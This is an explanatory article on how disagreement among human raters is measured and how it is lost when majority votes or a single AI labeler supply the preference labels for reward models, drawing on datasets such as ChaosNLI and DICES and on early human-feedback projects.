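# Loss of human disagreement as a signal when one AI labeler replaces many raters

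## How disagreement among raters is measured, and how labels become rewards

Developers train AI assistants partly on judgments about which of two answers is better. At first people made these judgments, often crowdworkers, whom research papers call raters or annotators. Language models now do much of this labeling (as AI labelers), and they also score other models' answers in evaluations. Using an AI labeler saves money and time, but it changes what the labels contain. Ten people who label the same item often split, and the split can show that a question is contested or that its wording allows two readings. A single AI labeler tends to return one confident answer. How much information is lost depends on why the people disagreed and on whether the training procedure used their disagreement.

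### From a comparison to a trained assistant

In the most common task, a rater reads a prompt and two answers, then picks the better answer. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, give an example from PRISM, a public collection of such comparisons. Someone asked who the South African president is. One model answered "Jacob Zuma"; another named Cyril Ramaphosa and warned that political positions can change. The rater preferred the second, longer answer. The two answers and the rater's choice make a preference pair. Developers ask for comparisons because people often find it much easier to choose between two answers than to write an ideal one.

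Developers train a reward model on a large set of such pairs. They take a pretrained language model and replace its final layer, which predicts the next word, with one that outputs a single number, the reward. Training adjusts the model until preferred answers tend to get higher rewards than rejected ones. In the last stage, the assistant writes answers, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm makes high-scoring answers more likely, with a penalty that keeps the assistant close to the model it started from. Raters need not take part in this stage, so their disagreement affects the assistant only if the reward reflects it.

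### Why raters disagree

Some disagreement among raters comes from mistakes, such as misreading the instructions or clicking the wrong button. *Data Annotation as Measurement* (Harvey, Koenecke and Kizilcec, 2026) gives the example of a photo of a tree labeled as a strawberry. More careful raters would remove this kind of disagreement, and no useful information would be lost.

Even careful raters disagree when an item is ambiguous. *Not All Subjectivity Is the Same!* (2026) gives the example of a sentence that begins "Berlin decided". A rater who must mark names as places or organizations can defend either label unless the instructions say how to label a city that stands for a government. An item can also lack information the rater needs. For example, whether a post with a reclaimed slur is hate speech depends on who wrote it.

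Raters also disagree because their tastes differ. *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck* (Xu, T.Y.S.S and Plank, 2025) shows two replies to a request for five blue cocktails. One begins with the ingredients and the other with a cheerful remark about blue drinks, and two raters preferred different replies. No clarification would resolve this disagreement unless the developer imposed a house style.

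Raters' beliefs can also differ by group. Sap and colleagues found in 2022 that conservative raters are less likely to rate anti-Black language as toxic. *NUTMEG* (2025) cites this result and presents a method for distinguishing such patterns from error. But group averages predict individuals' labels poorly. *Beyond Consensus*, Xu and Jurgens's 2026 survey of more than 110 works, reports that demographic traits do not consistently explain who gives which label on less socially charged tasks, such as judging word similarity.

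Researchers use "human label variation" for disagreement that comes from ambiguity, taste or outlook, and "error" for labels with no valid reason behind them. A single disagreement can involve both, and they are hard to separate. Asking the same rater again should help, because raters are less likely to repeat a slip than a label they believe in. Xu and Jurgens cite a study in which raters gave inconsistent answers about 25 percent of the time across four language tasks, so some of the variation in a dataset may come from individual raters changing their answers. Researchers rarely report such repeat tests. Harvey and colleagues cite a count of 56 papers that do, out of more than 80,000 in the main archive of language-processing research. They also describe project managers who treat low agreement as bad work and refuse to pay the raters, which doesn't fix the problem when the task is ambiguous.

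### Putting numbers on a split

Suppose ten raters compare answers A and B, and seven prefer A. The label distribution is the share of raters who prefer each answer, here 0.7 for A and 0.3 for B. It estimates the chance that a person drawn at random from the same population would prefer each one. With only ten raters the estimate is rough, and the 95 percent confidence interval for A's true share runs from about 40 to 89 percent. With a hundred raters and the same proportions, the interval narrows to about 60 to 78 percent.

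Variance and entropy both express how divided the raters are. With p as the share who chose A, the variance is p(1 − p), which comes to 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.21. It runs from 0 for unanimity to 0.25 for an even split. Entropy is the sum of −p log p over all the possible labels, and so also covers items with more than two. For the 7 to 3 item it is

−0.7 log₂ 0.7 − 0.3 log₂ 0.3 ≈ 0.88 bits,

where an even split would give 1 bit. On both measures the item sits much closer to an even split than to unanimity, which may surprise anyone who thinks of 70 percent as a comfortable majority.

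Neither measure records which answer won. As Ni, Fan and colleagues (2025), in *Can Reasoning Help Large Language Models Capture Human Annotator Disagreement?*, point out, shares of 0.2 and 0.8 have the same variance. Checking an AI labeler's distribution against the human one therefore takes a distance between distributions, and a common choice is the Jensen-Shannon divergence. Call the human distribution P, the labeler's Q, and their average M. Then

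JSD(P, Q) = ½ KL(P‖M) + ½ KL(Q‖M),

where KL(P‖M) is the sum of P log(P/M) over the labels. In bits, the result is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions with no label in common. A labeler that puts everything on A scores 0.17 against the 7 to 3 split and 0.31 against an even one.

Agreement coefficients describe a whole dataset. Two raters who each choose A on 70 percent of items, independently of one another, will agree on 58 percent of them by luck (0.7² + 0.3²). Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

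kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

If the two actually agree on 79 percent of items, kappa is 0.5. Kraus and Kroll (2025), in *Maximizing Signal in Human-Model Preference Alignment*, recommend Fleiss' kappa for larger groups in which everyone labels every item, and Krippendorff's alpha, which makes a similar correction, where raters see different items. A kappa of 0.5 can come from mild disagreement on every item or deep division on a few, and we can't tell which from the coefficient alone.

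High agreement doesn't prove that labels are good, either. Kraus and Kroll retell the story of a research team that wrote strict rules for coding violence on television. The team got its raters to agree, but the rules put the comedy show *America's Funniest Home Videos* in the same category as the crime show *Walker, Texas Ranger*.

### The reward gap for a 70/30 pair

Most reward models rest on the Bradley-Terry model of 1952, which turns two rewards into a probability of preference:

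P(A preferred to B) = logistic(r_A − r_B), with logistic(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)).

Equal rewards give A a 0.5 probability of being preferred, and a gap of 2 in favor of A gives 0.88. Only the gap matters, so adding 10 to both rewards doesn't change the probability.

Training fits rewards to make the recorded choices as probable as possible. If 70 percent of raters prefer A to B and every label is kept, training maximizes 0.7 ln logistic(d) + 0.3 ln logistic(−d), where d is the reward gap r_A − r_B. The slope of this expression is 0.7 − logistic(d), which is zero when d = ln(0.7/0.3), or about 0.85. A larger gap would lower the log-probability of the B labels by more than it raised that of the A labels. At the maximum, logistic(d) = 0.7, so the reward gap records the raters' split exactly.

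If the labels are merged into one majority label, A, the labels for B disappear and the quantity to maximize becomes ln logistic(d). Its slope, 1 − logistic(d), is positive for every d, so even at a gap of 5, where the predicted preference is 0.993, a larger gap does slightly better. An AI labeler that picks A every time produces the same data, and the gap again grows without limit. *Margin Matching Preference Optimization* (2024) makes the general point that a target probability of 1 is attainable only at an infinite gap. In *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences*, Gheshlaghi Azar, Rowland and colleagues (2024) conclude that the optimal assistant would never produce B, however heavy the penalty for drifting from the starting model. They add that a small sample of raters can be unanimous even when the population is not. Three raters from a population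 that prefers A 70/30 will all choose A about a third of the time.

Real reward models assign finite rewards because developers regularize them (penalize extreme values). Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues think this underfitting is much of the reason the method works in practice. *Bayesian Preference Learning for Test-Time Steerable Reward Models* (2026) nonetheless describes predicted preferences converging to 1 as a common failure.

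Small panels also weaken the effect. An example is a set of many pairs so alike that the reward model cannot tell one pair from another, where the population splits 70/30 on every pair and new raters are drawn for each.

| Label kept for each pair | Share of pairs labeled A | Fitted reward gap |
|---|---|---|
| One rater's choice | 70% | 0.85 |
| Majority of 3 raters | 78% | 1.29 |
| Majority of 5 raters | 84% | 1.64 |
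| Majority of 11 raters | 92% | 2.47 |
| AI labeler that always picks A | 100% | no finite value |

Cheng, Asi and Duchi (2022), in *How many labelers do you have?*, prove a more general result in a simplified model of m raters per item. A model fitted to the individual labels recovers the true probabilities, while fitting to majority labels inflates the scale of the scores by roughly the square root of m. They also find that majority labels are more robust when the assumed model of how people label is wrong.

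### What one label per pair can preserve

A dataset with one label per pair, as in the first row of the table, can preserve the split among raters even though no single pair shows disagreement. If a thousand different people each label one of a thousand similar pairs, about 700 choose A and 300 choose B, and the reward model learns a reward gap of about 0.85 between A and B. This works only if the labels come from different people. If one rater labeled all thousand pairs, the labels would reflect only that person's taste, and much the same is true of a single AI labeler.

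Even with different people the recovery is fragile, because it needs a reward model that learns which kinds of prompt divide raters. The models that Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) trained for *Diverging Preferences* did not learn this. Even with every individual label kept, they favored one answer on divisive pairs about as firmly as on pairs where raters agreed.

Pooled labels also don't show which raters cast the 30 percent of votes against A. The vote share is the same whether 70 percent of raters always prefer A and the rest always prefer B, or every rater wavers and picks A seven times in ten. Liu and colleagues note that the standard formula assumes all raters share one preference mechanism. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) cites a proof that pairwise choices alone cannot identify distinct types of rater, and that doing so requires rankings of three or more answers.

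Standard preference learning also loses the strength of a preference. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) describes a hypothetical college-admissions chatbot whose users are mostly well off. Most of them prefer other content to information about the Pell Grant, an American aid program for low-income students. If 80 percent of users are well off and choose against the grant information, and the rest choose for it, the fitted reward gap is ln(0.8/0.2), about 1.39. The gap is the same whether the poorer users care slightly or cannot afford college without the grant. The paper proves that standard preference learning ranks answers by Borda count, the average share of comparisons that an answer wins against the alternatives.

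Even a faithful reward model does not guarantee that the assistant will give varied answers. At the theoretical optimum, training multiplies the starting odds of A over B by e^(d/τ), where d is the reward gap between them and τ sets the strength of the penalty for drifting from the starting model. With τ at 0.1 and even starting odds, the correct gap of 0.85 already favors A by nearly 5,000 to 1. The small gap is still a usable sign that raters disagreed about the pair.

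### Confidence in an answer and a forecast of the split

Instead of a bare verdict, developers can take a probability from the AI labeler, say 0.95 for A, and train on it as a soft label. The reward gap then stays finite, at ln(0.95/0.05) or about 2.94, but that is more than three times the gap the human split supports. The 0.95 may be sound, but it isn't an estimate of the share of people who prefer A.

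In a set of 100 questions, 60 percent of people might favor one answer to each. A labeler that is 99 percent confident on every question, and picks the majority answer on 99 of them, is well calibrated, meaning that its confidence matches its accuracy. But its output doesn't show that 40 percent of people disagree. A labeler that reported 60 percent confidence in the majority answer every time would predict the split perfectly but look badly underconfident when scored on picking that answer.

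Baan, Aziz and colleagues (2022) showed this on real data in *Stop Measuring Calibration When Humans Disagree*, using items with 100 human labels each. An "oracle" that output the human split had a calibration error of 0.25 against the majority label, worse than the 0.14 of RoBERTa, a 2019 language model. A standard correction cut RoBERTa's calibration error to 0.03, but reduced its average distance from the human split (half the sum of the absolute differences) only from 0.26 to 0.22.

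The opposite confusion can arise on questions that have a correct answer, where a vote share can be mistaken for the probability of being correct. *On the Calibration of Crowdsourcing Aggregators* (2026) gives the example of votes split 0.6, 0.2, 0.1 and 0.1 over four options. That reading of the 0.6 is justified only if the leading option is correct on 60 percent of the questions with those shares. If six out of ten people get the same total for a long restaurant bill and the other four each get a different one, the six are almost certainly right. There is no correct answer about the blue cocktails, so only the split can be forecast.

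Being good at predicting the majority label does not make a model good at predicting what proportion of people would disagree. Ni and colleagues found that models from the DeepSeek-R1 family, whose training rewards reasoning toward a single checkable answer, were better at the first task than the second.

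## Datasets with many raters per item: ChaosNLI and DICES

Developers usually collect three to five labels per item and often publish only the merged result. With so few labels, a 3-to-2 vote could come from an evenly divided public or from two careless raters. A few research groups have collected fifty or more labels per item, which is enough to tell these cases apart.

### From noise to signal

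For a long time most researchers treated disagreement as noise. Kraus and Kroll describe the usual remedies: some teams took a majority vote, some had raters discuss each disputed item until they agreed on one label, and others took low agreement as a sign that an item was hard and dropped it from the dataset. These remedies assume that every item has one true label, which raters perceive imperfectly. That assumption suited early language processing, when, as Xu and colleagues recount, domain experts labeled data for narrow tasks such as finding the names in a text. Later, crowdsourcing brought in many more raters, and raters were asked vaguer questions about web content, such as whether a post is hateful.

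Lora Aroyo and Chris Welty challenged the assumption in their 2015 article "Truth Is a Lie". They had already argued that disagreement can be a sign of vagueness or ambiguity in the item, and so useful to a model. In 2019 Ellie Pavlick and Tom Kwiatkowski had 50 crowdworkers label each of nearly 500 items from a reasoning task that many researchers considered objective, and found reproducible disagreements. Barbara Plank named the phenomenon "human label variation" in 2022.

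Some researchers went further and proposed keeping every label on subjective tasks, arguing that no rater's view is more correct than another's. Kraus and Kroll object that every dataset also contains mistakes. They would use the type of task to decide whether disagreement is error. Counting how many times the name "Susan" appears in a document has one right answer, so any disagreement is error. Whether a sentence is sexist depends on raters' experiences and beliefs, so disagreement is expected.

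### ChaosNLI: a hundred labels per item

In natural language inference, a rater reads a premise and a hypothesis and decides whether the premise makes the hypothesis definitely true (entailment), definitely false (contradiction) or neither (neutral). Nie, Zhou and Bansal (2020) introduced ChaosNLI in *What Can We Learn from Collective Human Opinions on Natural Language Inference Data?* They gathered 100 new labels for each of 3,113 such items from two standard collections, SNLI and MNLI. ChaosNLI also covers 1,532 items from a related task, in which raters pick the more likely of two explanations for an event.

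The researchers expected disagreement, so they couldn't use it to catch careless raters. Instead, they tested raters on easy items, for which more than 95 percent of 50 earlier raters had given the same answer. About 40 percent of applicants failed the entry test. During the real work, one item in ten was a hidden check, and raters who did badly on these lost access. Raters earned up to 50 cents for ten items, so a hundred labels for one item cost roughly $5.

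The new majority differed from the original label on 25 percent of the SNLI items and 32 percent of the MNLI items. These rates are high partly because Nie and colleagues chose only items on which exactly three of the five original raters had agreed. The changed labels make up 4 percent of the full SNLI development set and 5 percent of the full MNLI set, each of which has about 10,000 items. The small number of original raters could explain most of these changes. When five raters from a population that splits 70/30 vote 3 to 2, the three hold the population's minority view 30 percent of the time.

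One premise describes a person "gliding with a huge parachute attached to them" at sunrise. The hypothesis is that the person is falling to safety with the parachute. Three of the original raters chose entailment and two chose neutral, so the official label was entailment. Of the hundred new raters, 50 chose entailment and 50 chose neutral.

More labels can also turn a split vote into near-agreement. Another premise describes a woman on a bench wearing headphones, and the hypothesis is that she is listening to music. The original vote was again 3 to 2 for entailment, but 93 of the hundred new raters chose neutral. If only 7 percent of people favor entailment, a group of five raters would still favor it about once in 300 times, so this will happen occasionally among 10,000 items. The original raters may also have understood the task differently.

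Unanimity among five raters doesn't guarantee consensus in a larger group either. In a pilot, Nie and colleagues collected 50 labels for each of 100 SNLI items on which all five original raters had agreed. The average entropy was 0.31, about what an item has when 5 to 10 percent of raters dissent. The SNLI items in ChaosNLI averaged 0.80.

### Do new raters split the same way?

If a split among raters reflects the population, it should recur when different people label the item. To test this, Nie and colleagues took 200 random items from each of their three sets and had each item labeled by 100 new raters who had not worked on the main collection. The new raters' majority label matched the main collection's majority on 94 percent of the SNLI items and 86 percent of the MNLI items, but it matched the original five-rater label on only 78 and 66 percent.

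The two panels' proportions were also close, with an average Jensen-Shannon distance (the square root of the divergence defined earlier) of 0.06 for SNLI and 0.07 for MNLI. Two panels of 100 drawn from the same population would differ by about that much by chance. The best language model that Nie and colleagues tested in 2020 was 0.22 away from the human split on SNLI. On MNLI, none of the models did better than assigning one third to each label.

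Those models had learned from single labels. Kohli (2026), in *Metric-Dependent Annotation Saturation for Learning from Label Distributions*, compared a small model trained on the full ChaosNLI splits with one trained on majority labels. Training on the splits raised the correlation between the model's uncertainty and the raters' disagreement on new items from 0.49 to 0.64. Kohli also tried label smoothing, which needs no extra raters because it takes the majority label and moves a fixed share of the probability to the other labels on every item. It did not improve the correlation at any of five settings, because it treats clear and ambiguous items alike and so lacks the information in the human splits about which items divide people.

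A disagreement that recurs with a new panel can still come from a shared mistake. If a fifth of people misread a double negative, about a fifth of the next panel will misread it too. Researchers can find such cases only by asking the dissenters for their reasons.

### VariErr: do dissenters stand by their reasons?

For *VariErr NLI* (2024), Weber-Genzel, Peng and colleagues had four annotators relabel 500 of the MNLI items in ChaosNLI. The annotators could give an item more than one label, and wrote a one-sentence explanation for each label they gave. At least a month later, the same four people judged whether each of the 1,933 explanations, including their own, made sense for its label, without being shown who wrote it. Weber-Genzel and colleagues count a label as an error if nobody who gave it judged that their own explanation made sense.

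One premise reads, "Tommy brought the picture down with terrific force on his head." The hypothesis is that Tommy hurt his head doing so. Three annotators chose entailment because the picture hit Tommy. One of them also chose neutral because "his" might refer to another man. The fourth annotator chose contradiction, reasoning that Tommy felt strong emotion and not pain. That annotator later rejected this explanation, which leaves entailment and neutral as valid labels and contradiction as an error.

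The annotators had given the 500 items 878 distinct labels, of which 129, or 14.7 percent, turned out to be errors. The 878 include labels nobody disputed. Disagreement requires a second or third label on an item, and there were 378 of those, so errors make up at most about a third of the variation. Removing them left an average of 1.5 labels per item.

The share of labels that fail depends on who judges them. If at least two of the other three annotators must accept an explanation for a label, 27 percent of the labels fail. But the other annotators can also be more lenient than the one who wrote the explanation. One premise says that newspaper inserts might cost as little as 5 or 6 cents, which gives only a lowest price. One annotator explained that a price of $5 contradicted this premise, then retracted the explanation, but two others accepted it.

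Chew, Eckman and colleagues (2026), in *From Ground Truth to Measurement*, reanalyzed these judgments to see where the disagreement came from. Some annotators were stricter than others about everyone's explanations, some items were difficult for everyone, and certain pairs of annotators accepted each other's reasoning more often than those two factors would predict. Random slips would not produce such stable patterns. Annotators were also less likely to take back a label on an ambiguous item than on a clear one. Chew and colleagues call their result "evidence toward, not a proof of" human label variation, because two people who share a bad shortcut, such as relying on words that appear in both sentences, can also agree regularly. With only four annotators, all working on one task, the estimates of how much people differ are rough.

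### DICES: safety ratings from two countries

In *DICES Dataset*, Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues (2023) collected many ratings on a more contested subject, the safety of chatbot answers. People tried to provoke a chatbot into an undesirable or unsafe reply in at most five turns, and raters judged the chatbot's last reply. Many of the conversations are still mild. *SimBench* (2025), a benchmark of how well language models predict human answers, reprints one that ends with the chatbot saying "You don't have to talk to me if you don't want to though."

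DICES has two parts. DICES-990 contains 990 conversations with 60 to 70 ratings each, from a pool of 93 raters in India and 80 in the United States. For DICES-350, 123 American raters each rated all 350 conversations. They were recruited for a balance of ages and ethnic groups. Aroyo and colleagues removed 19 raters for poor work, such as rushing or giving every conversation the same label, which left 104 ratings per conversation.

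For each conversation in DICES-350, raters answered 16 safety questions about problems such as harmful content, unfair bias and misinformation. A single "yes" made the rating unsafe. Just over 60 percent of all ratings were safe, 33 percent unsafe and 6 percent unsure. In a conversation that matched these averages, about 34 of the 104 raters would have seen a safety problem, but the majority label would still be "safe".

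Trust and safety experts also rated every conversation in DICES-350. They rated 30 percent of the conversations (about 105) unsafe when the crowd's majority rated them safe. The reverse happened in only 4 percent. The experts work for the company and write its rating guidelines, so their ratings reflect the company's standard, and the crowd was not necessarily wrong. But if some raters agreed with the experts on those 105 conversations, a majority label would discard their votes.

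On a reliability measure, Latino raters agreed with one another significantly more than other groups did. On two simpler measures, entropy and the share of raters who chose the most popular answer, white raters agreed most and multiracial raters least. The results may differ because reliability coefficients correct for chance. Raters in a group that calls nearly every conversation safe will agree often, even if they call different conversations unsafe. The groups were also small, with 25 white and 13 multiracial raters. Later studies use the DICES ratings to test AI labelers that answer as members of such groups.

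DICES has no second round like VariErr's, but raters who answer "yes" also indicate the kind of harm, which gives part of their reason. Aroyo and colleagues write that separating sincere differences of belief from mistakes and poor task design will take more work.

### Offensiveness across 21 countries

Two countries are a narrow base for claims about culture, but D3code, a 2024 dataset by Aida Mostafazadeh Davani and colleagues, covers 21. *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling* (Pandita, Welty and colleagues, 2026) describes it as 4,554 items that 4,309 raters of different ages and genders labeled for offensiveness. That is an average of about 205 raters per country.

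Country labels show who cast the votes in a pooled split. Suppose half the raters of a sentence live in country X, where 90 percent find it offensive, and half in country Y, where 10 percent do. The pooled result is 50/50, and a breakdown of the variance shows how much of the division runs between the countries:

0.25 (total) = 0.09 (within countries) + 0.16 (between countries).

If people in each country were evenly divided, the entire variance of 0.25 would lie within countries. A developer could respond to disagreement between countries by treating the sentence differently in X and Y, but that would not help with disagreement within each country.

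### How many raters a split requires

Suppose 60 percent of a population prefers answer A and 40 percent prefers answer B. The table shows what randomly drawn panels of different sizes would report.

| Raters | Typical error in A's share (standard error) | Chance that B wins the vote | Chance of a unanimous panel |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 28 points | 35% | 28% |
| 10 | 15 points | 17%, plus a 20% chance of a tie | 0.6% |
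| 100 | 5 points | 2%, plus a 1% chance of a tie | practically none |

With three raters, the share choosing A can only be 0, 33, 67 or 100 percent, so they cannot distinguish a 60/40 item from a 75/25 one. Ten raters will usually show that an item is contested, but not how contested it is. The error in the estimated share shrinks with the square root of the number of raters, so halving it takes four times as many people.

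Kohli measured the same effect on ChaosNLI by drawing smaller panels from each item's 100 labels. Entropy estimated from 3 raters had a correlation of 0.44 with the entropy from all 100. The correlation rose to 0.74 with 10 raters and 0.85 with 20. Small panels are least accurate on the less popular labels. The estimated shares of those labels were off by an average of 9.7 points with 5 raters and 6.8 points with 10.

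A model can partly make up for small panels by learning from many items at once. Kohli found that training on 3 labels per item gave 81 percent of the improvement that training on 100 gave in matching the human splits, but only 51 percent of the improvement in identifying which items divide people. Reaching 89 percent on that second measure took 20 labels per item. The gap was similar for safety ratings from DICES-990, with 90 and 62 percent at 3 labels.

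Evaluations need larger panels of raters when they measure disagreement. Pandita and colleagues used simulations to compare a model that reproduced the raters' answers with a copy that had 30 percent of its answers randomly altered. On DICES-350, 1,000 ratings, with 100 raters on each of 10 items, were enough to reliably identify the better model using a measure that compared whole distributions. Using accuracy against the most common label required 5,000 ratings, at 40 per item. *How Many Ratings per Item are Necessary for Reliable Significance Testing?* (2024) found that, on a fixed budget, collecting as many as 100 responses per item can make a comparison more reproducible.

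*Finding Replicable Human Evaluations via Stable Ranking Probability* (2024) instead supports spending the money on more items. It found that one rating on each of n documents ranked systems more consistently than two ratings on each of n/2 documents. The two results are compatible because a ranking of systems averages over many documents and doesn't require knowing how raters split on any one of them. A second rating would reveal little about that split anyway.

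Small panels remain common even in research on replacing raters with AI. *AltRA-Test* (November 2026), a method for deciding whether an AI judge can replace human raters, used three human labels per item in its standard experiments. It also tested panels of up to ten raters on six datasets with low agreement, including ChaosNLI and DICES-350.

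## Human feedback before AI labelers: one label per comparison

The best-known human-feedback projects of 2017 to 2022 did not train on disagreement about individual items. Most comparisons went to one rater, so there was no disagreement to record. Where teams collected several labels for the same item, they mainly used them to check workers and report data quality.

### Disagreement among reward models

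In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017), Christiano, Leike and colleagues used human comparisons to train simulated robots and Atari-playing agents. Contractors watched two clips of 1 to 2 seconds each and picked the better one, usually within 3 to 5 seconds. They could also call the clips equally good, which counted as half a vote for each. The researchers dropped any pair the contractors couldn't compare.

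The researchers assumed that people answer at random 10 percent of the time, however obvious the choice. If clip A's reward exceeds clip B's by d, the predicted share of people choosing A is 0.9 × logistic(d) + 0.05, which never exceeds 95 percent. For a pair that splits raters 70/30, the fitted gap is 0.96, compared with 0.85 without this assumption, because the model treats some of the votes for B as errors. At 95/5, it treats all the votes for B as errors, and the fitted gap grows without limit. The error rate is the same for every pair, so the model can't distinguish careless answers from considered minority views.

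Christiano and colleagues used disagreement among reward models to choose which pairs of clips people would label. They trained three models on different random samples of the labels, generated ten times as many candidate pairs as they needed, and kept the pairs on which the models' predictions varied most. In some tasks this worked worse than picking pairs at random. *Benchmarks and Algorithms for Offline Preference-Based Reward Learning* (2023) gives the measure as p(1 − p), where p is the share of models that favor one clip. The variance of human votes has the same formula, but models can disagree because they have seen too little data. With enough votes from an evenly divided public, all three models would give each clip a near 50 percent chance of winning, so the models would agree even though people still disagreed.

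On most of the Atari games, human labels did about as well as the same number of error-free synthetic labels, or slightly worse. Christiano and colleagues listed inconsistency between contractors as one possible reason for the worse results, along with mistakes and an uneven pace of work.

### Summaries and the search for agreement

Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, applied the method to text. Raters hired through the data-labeling company Scale AI chose the best of four story continuations or four summaries. To estimate agreement, the team collected answers from five different raters for each query in 5 percent of cases. At that rate, the 60,000 labels for a summarization task would cover about 50,000 queries, with five answers each for about 2,500 and one answer each for the rest.

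Two of the researchers also labeled a sample of the repeated queries. They picked the same option about 60 percent of the time, against 25 percent for guessing. Pairs of hired raters matched on 38 percent of the queries about positive tone and 46 percent of those about summaries of Reddit posts. (The paper's main text gives these two figures as agreement between researchers and hired raters, for which its appendix has 44 and 38 percent.)

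Ziegler and colleagues thought honest raters would disagree on such a task, because choosing among four flawed summaries means weighing one kind of flaw against another. But they saw this disagreement mainly as an obstacle to quality control. They doubted that averaging more labels would remove the practical difficulties, and suggested asking raters to describe a summary's problems instead. Two raters who name different faults may still agree that both are real.

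The hired raters also shared a preference that the researchers had not intended. They preferred the trained model's summaries of Reddit posts to human-written ones 96 percent of the time, although the model mostly copied whole sentences. Ziegler and colleagues suspected that some raters checked for copying as a quick test of accuracy.

In the next project, *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) tried to get raters to judge more as the researchers did. New raters labeled a shared set of summaries, and after some of the comparisons they immediately learned which summary the researchers had chosen and why. The team kept raters who were fast enough and agreed with the researchers often enough. Later, 10 to 20 percent of each rater's questions came from a shared pool. The team could use these to spot weak raters, and it showed raters the cases where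 they disagreed to help them improve.

Raters agreed with one another on 72 percent of the comparisons in the training data. For comparisons with enough labels, the most common answer among three raters matched the researchers' choice 77 percent of the time, compared with 72 percent for a single rater. The team still usually collected one label per comparison, to label as many comparisons as possible.

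The five-point gain gives a hint about how the disagreement was distributed. Suppose raters and researchers held the same mix of views. If every comparison split people 83/17, any two would agree 72 percent of the time, and a majority of three would match a researcher 78 percent of the time. If instead 44 percent of comparisons were unanimous and the rest split people evenly, any two would still agree 72 percent of the time, but a majority would match a researcher no more often than a single rater would. The reported figures look more like the first case, with moderate disagreement on many comparisons, though they come from a subset of the data.

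Stiennon and colleagues also tried removing doubtful labels, which generally made the reward model less accurate. Low-confidence labels were less useful than confident ones, but including them still helped. Dropping raters who agreed less with others didn't help either. The dissenting labels may have held information about preferences, or the model may have needed more data.

### WebGPT and InstructGPT

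In *WebGPT*, Nakano, Hilton and colleagues (2021) trained a model to search the web and answer questions with references. One comparison took a rater about ten minutes, so a second label for each of the 21,500 comparisons would have taken about 3,600 more hours. To monitor agreement, the researchers completed about 100 comparisons themselves and gave the same ones to every rater. Researchers and raters agreed 74 percent of the time, and raters agreed with each other 73 percent of the time.

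They also designed the task to reduce disagreement. Raters judged whether the references supported an answer's claims, and did not have to check whether the claims were true. They could rate coherence and unsupported information separately, but training used only their final overall choice.

*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes InstructGPT, a version of the language model GPT-3 trained to follow instructions. The team hired about 40 contractors, and one contractor ranked between four and nine answers to each prompt. A ranking of nine answers yields 36 pairs, and the dataset as a whole had about ten times as many pairs as prompts. But all 36 pairs come from one person's ranking, so they don't show how others would have ranked the same answers.

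Ouyang and colleagues write that one contractor labeled most comparisons "for cost reasons", and that repeat labels could show where contractors disagree, and so where one model is unlikely to satisfy all of them. They also question whether the average preference is the right target, and suggest that developers might give more weight to raters from a minority group when the text affects that group. The InstructGPT reward model did not use these ideas, which were proposed for later work.

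The contractors who produced the training data agreed with one another 72.6 percent of the time, and a separate group that produced none agreed 77.3 percent of the time. The researchers also divided their raters into five groups, trained reward models on four of them and tested how well the models predicted the fifth group's choices. Accuracy was 69.6 percent, compared with 72.4 percent for raters whose labels were in the training set. The drop is small, so the reward models had mostly learned preferences that the groups shared.

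### Anthropic's 2022 assistant

The AI company Anthropic gave raters more freedom. In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022), crowdworkers chatted with a model that offered two replies at each turn. They chose the more helpful reply, or the more harmful one when they were trying to provoke bad behavior, and the conversation continued with that reply. The person who wrote each message also judged the replies to it, so each pair normally had one label by design.

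Anthropic's researchers let crowdworkers decide what "helpful" and "harmful" meant. They hoped that varied data and the "wisdom of the crowd" would be as valuable as a smaller, more carefully checked dataset. But roughly 20 people had produced about 80 percent of the data by the time the team began selecting workers. The team selected them by spot-checking their writing, without screening for agreement. When the researchers later measured agreement on about 320 comparisons, they matched the crowdworkers only about 63 percent of the time, which they called poor.

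### Comparing the agreement figures

The raw percentages are hard to compare because guessing gives 25 percent agreement on a four-way choice and 50 percent on a two-way choice. The last column of the table corrects for this with the kappa formula.

| Project and people compared | Options | Agreement | Corrected for chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ziegler and colleagues: two researchers, Reddit summaries | 4 | 61% | 0.48 |
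| Ziegler and colleagues: hired raters, Reddit summaries | 4 | 46% | 0.28 |
| Stiennon and colleagues: hired raters | 2 | 72% | 0.44 |
| Nakano and colleagues: hired raters | 2 | 73% | 0.46 |
| Ouyang and colleagues: raters who made the training data | 2 | 72.6% | 0.45 |
| Ouyang and colleagues: separate group of raters | 2 | 77.3% | 0.55 |
| Anthropic's assistant: researchers and crowdworkers | 2 | 63% | 0.26 |

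After the correction, the 61 percent agreement between Ziegler's two researchers is equivalent to about 73 percent on a two-way choice, even though they had worked on the same project and discussed its aims.

### How screening narrows the pool

Testing raters for agreement with researchers screens out careless people, but also careful people with different tastes. Suppose 60 percent of applicants share the researchers' taste and agree with them on 85 percent of comparisons. The other 40 percent care about different qualities and agree on 65 percent. On a test of 20 comparisons with a pass mark of 75 percent, someone who clicks at random passes 2 percent of the time. Of the applicants who share the researchers' taste, 93 percent pass, compared with 25 percent of the others. People with the different taste therefore make up 15 percent of those who pass, down from 40 percent of applicants. On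 questions where the two tastes conflict, the labels split 85/15 instead of 60/40, and the fitted reward gap rises from 0.41 to about 1.7.

Collecting more labels from this pool would not recover the 60/40 split, because even a hundred raters per comparison would give a precise estimate of the wrong population's views.

Scale AI used a less direct method, according to Ziegler and colleagues. A few trusted raters labeled many items, and when several of them agreed on an item, Scale used it as a hidden test question for its freelancers. This avoided failing freelancers over items that divided the trusted raters, but a freelancer could still fail for not sharing a taste that all the trusted raters had.

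Ouyang and colleagues screened applicants for agreement with the researchers, both on ranking answers and on flagging sensitive text, with a flexible cutoff of 75 percent. They also wanted people who would notice content that might upset different groups, and asked applicants which topics and cultural groups they felt able to judge. Finally, they rated answers that applicants wrote to sensitive prompts.

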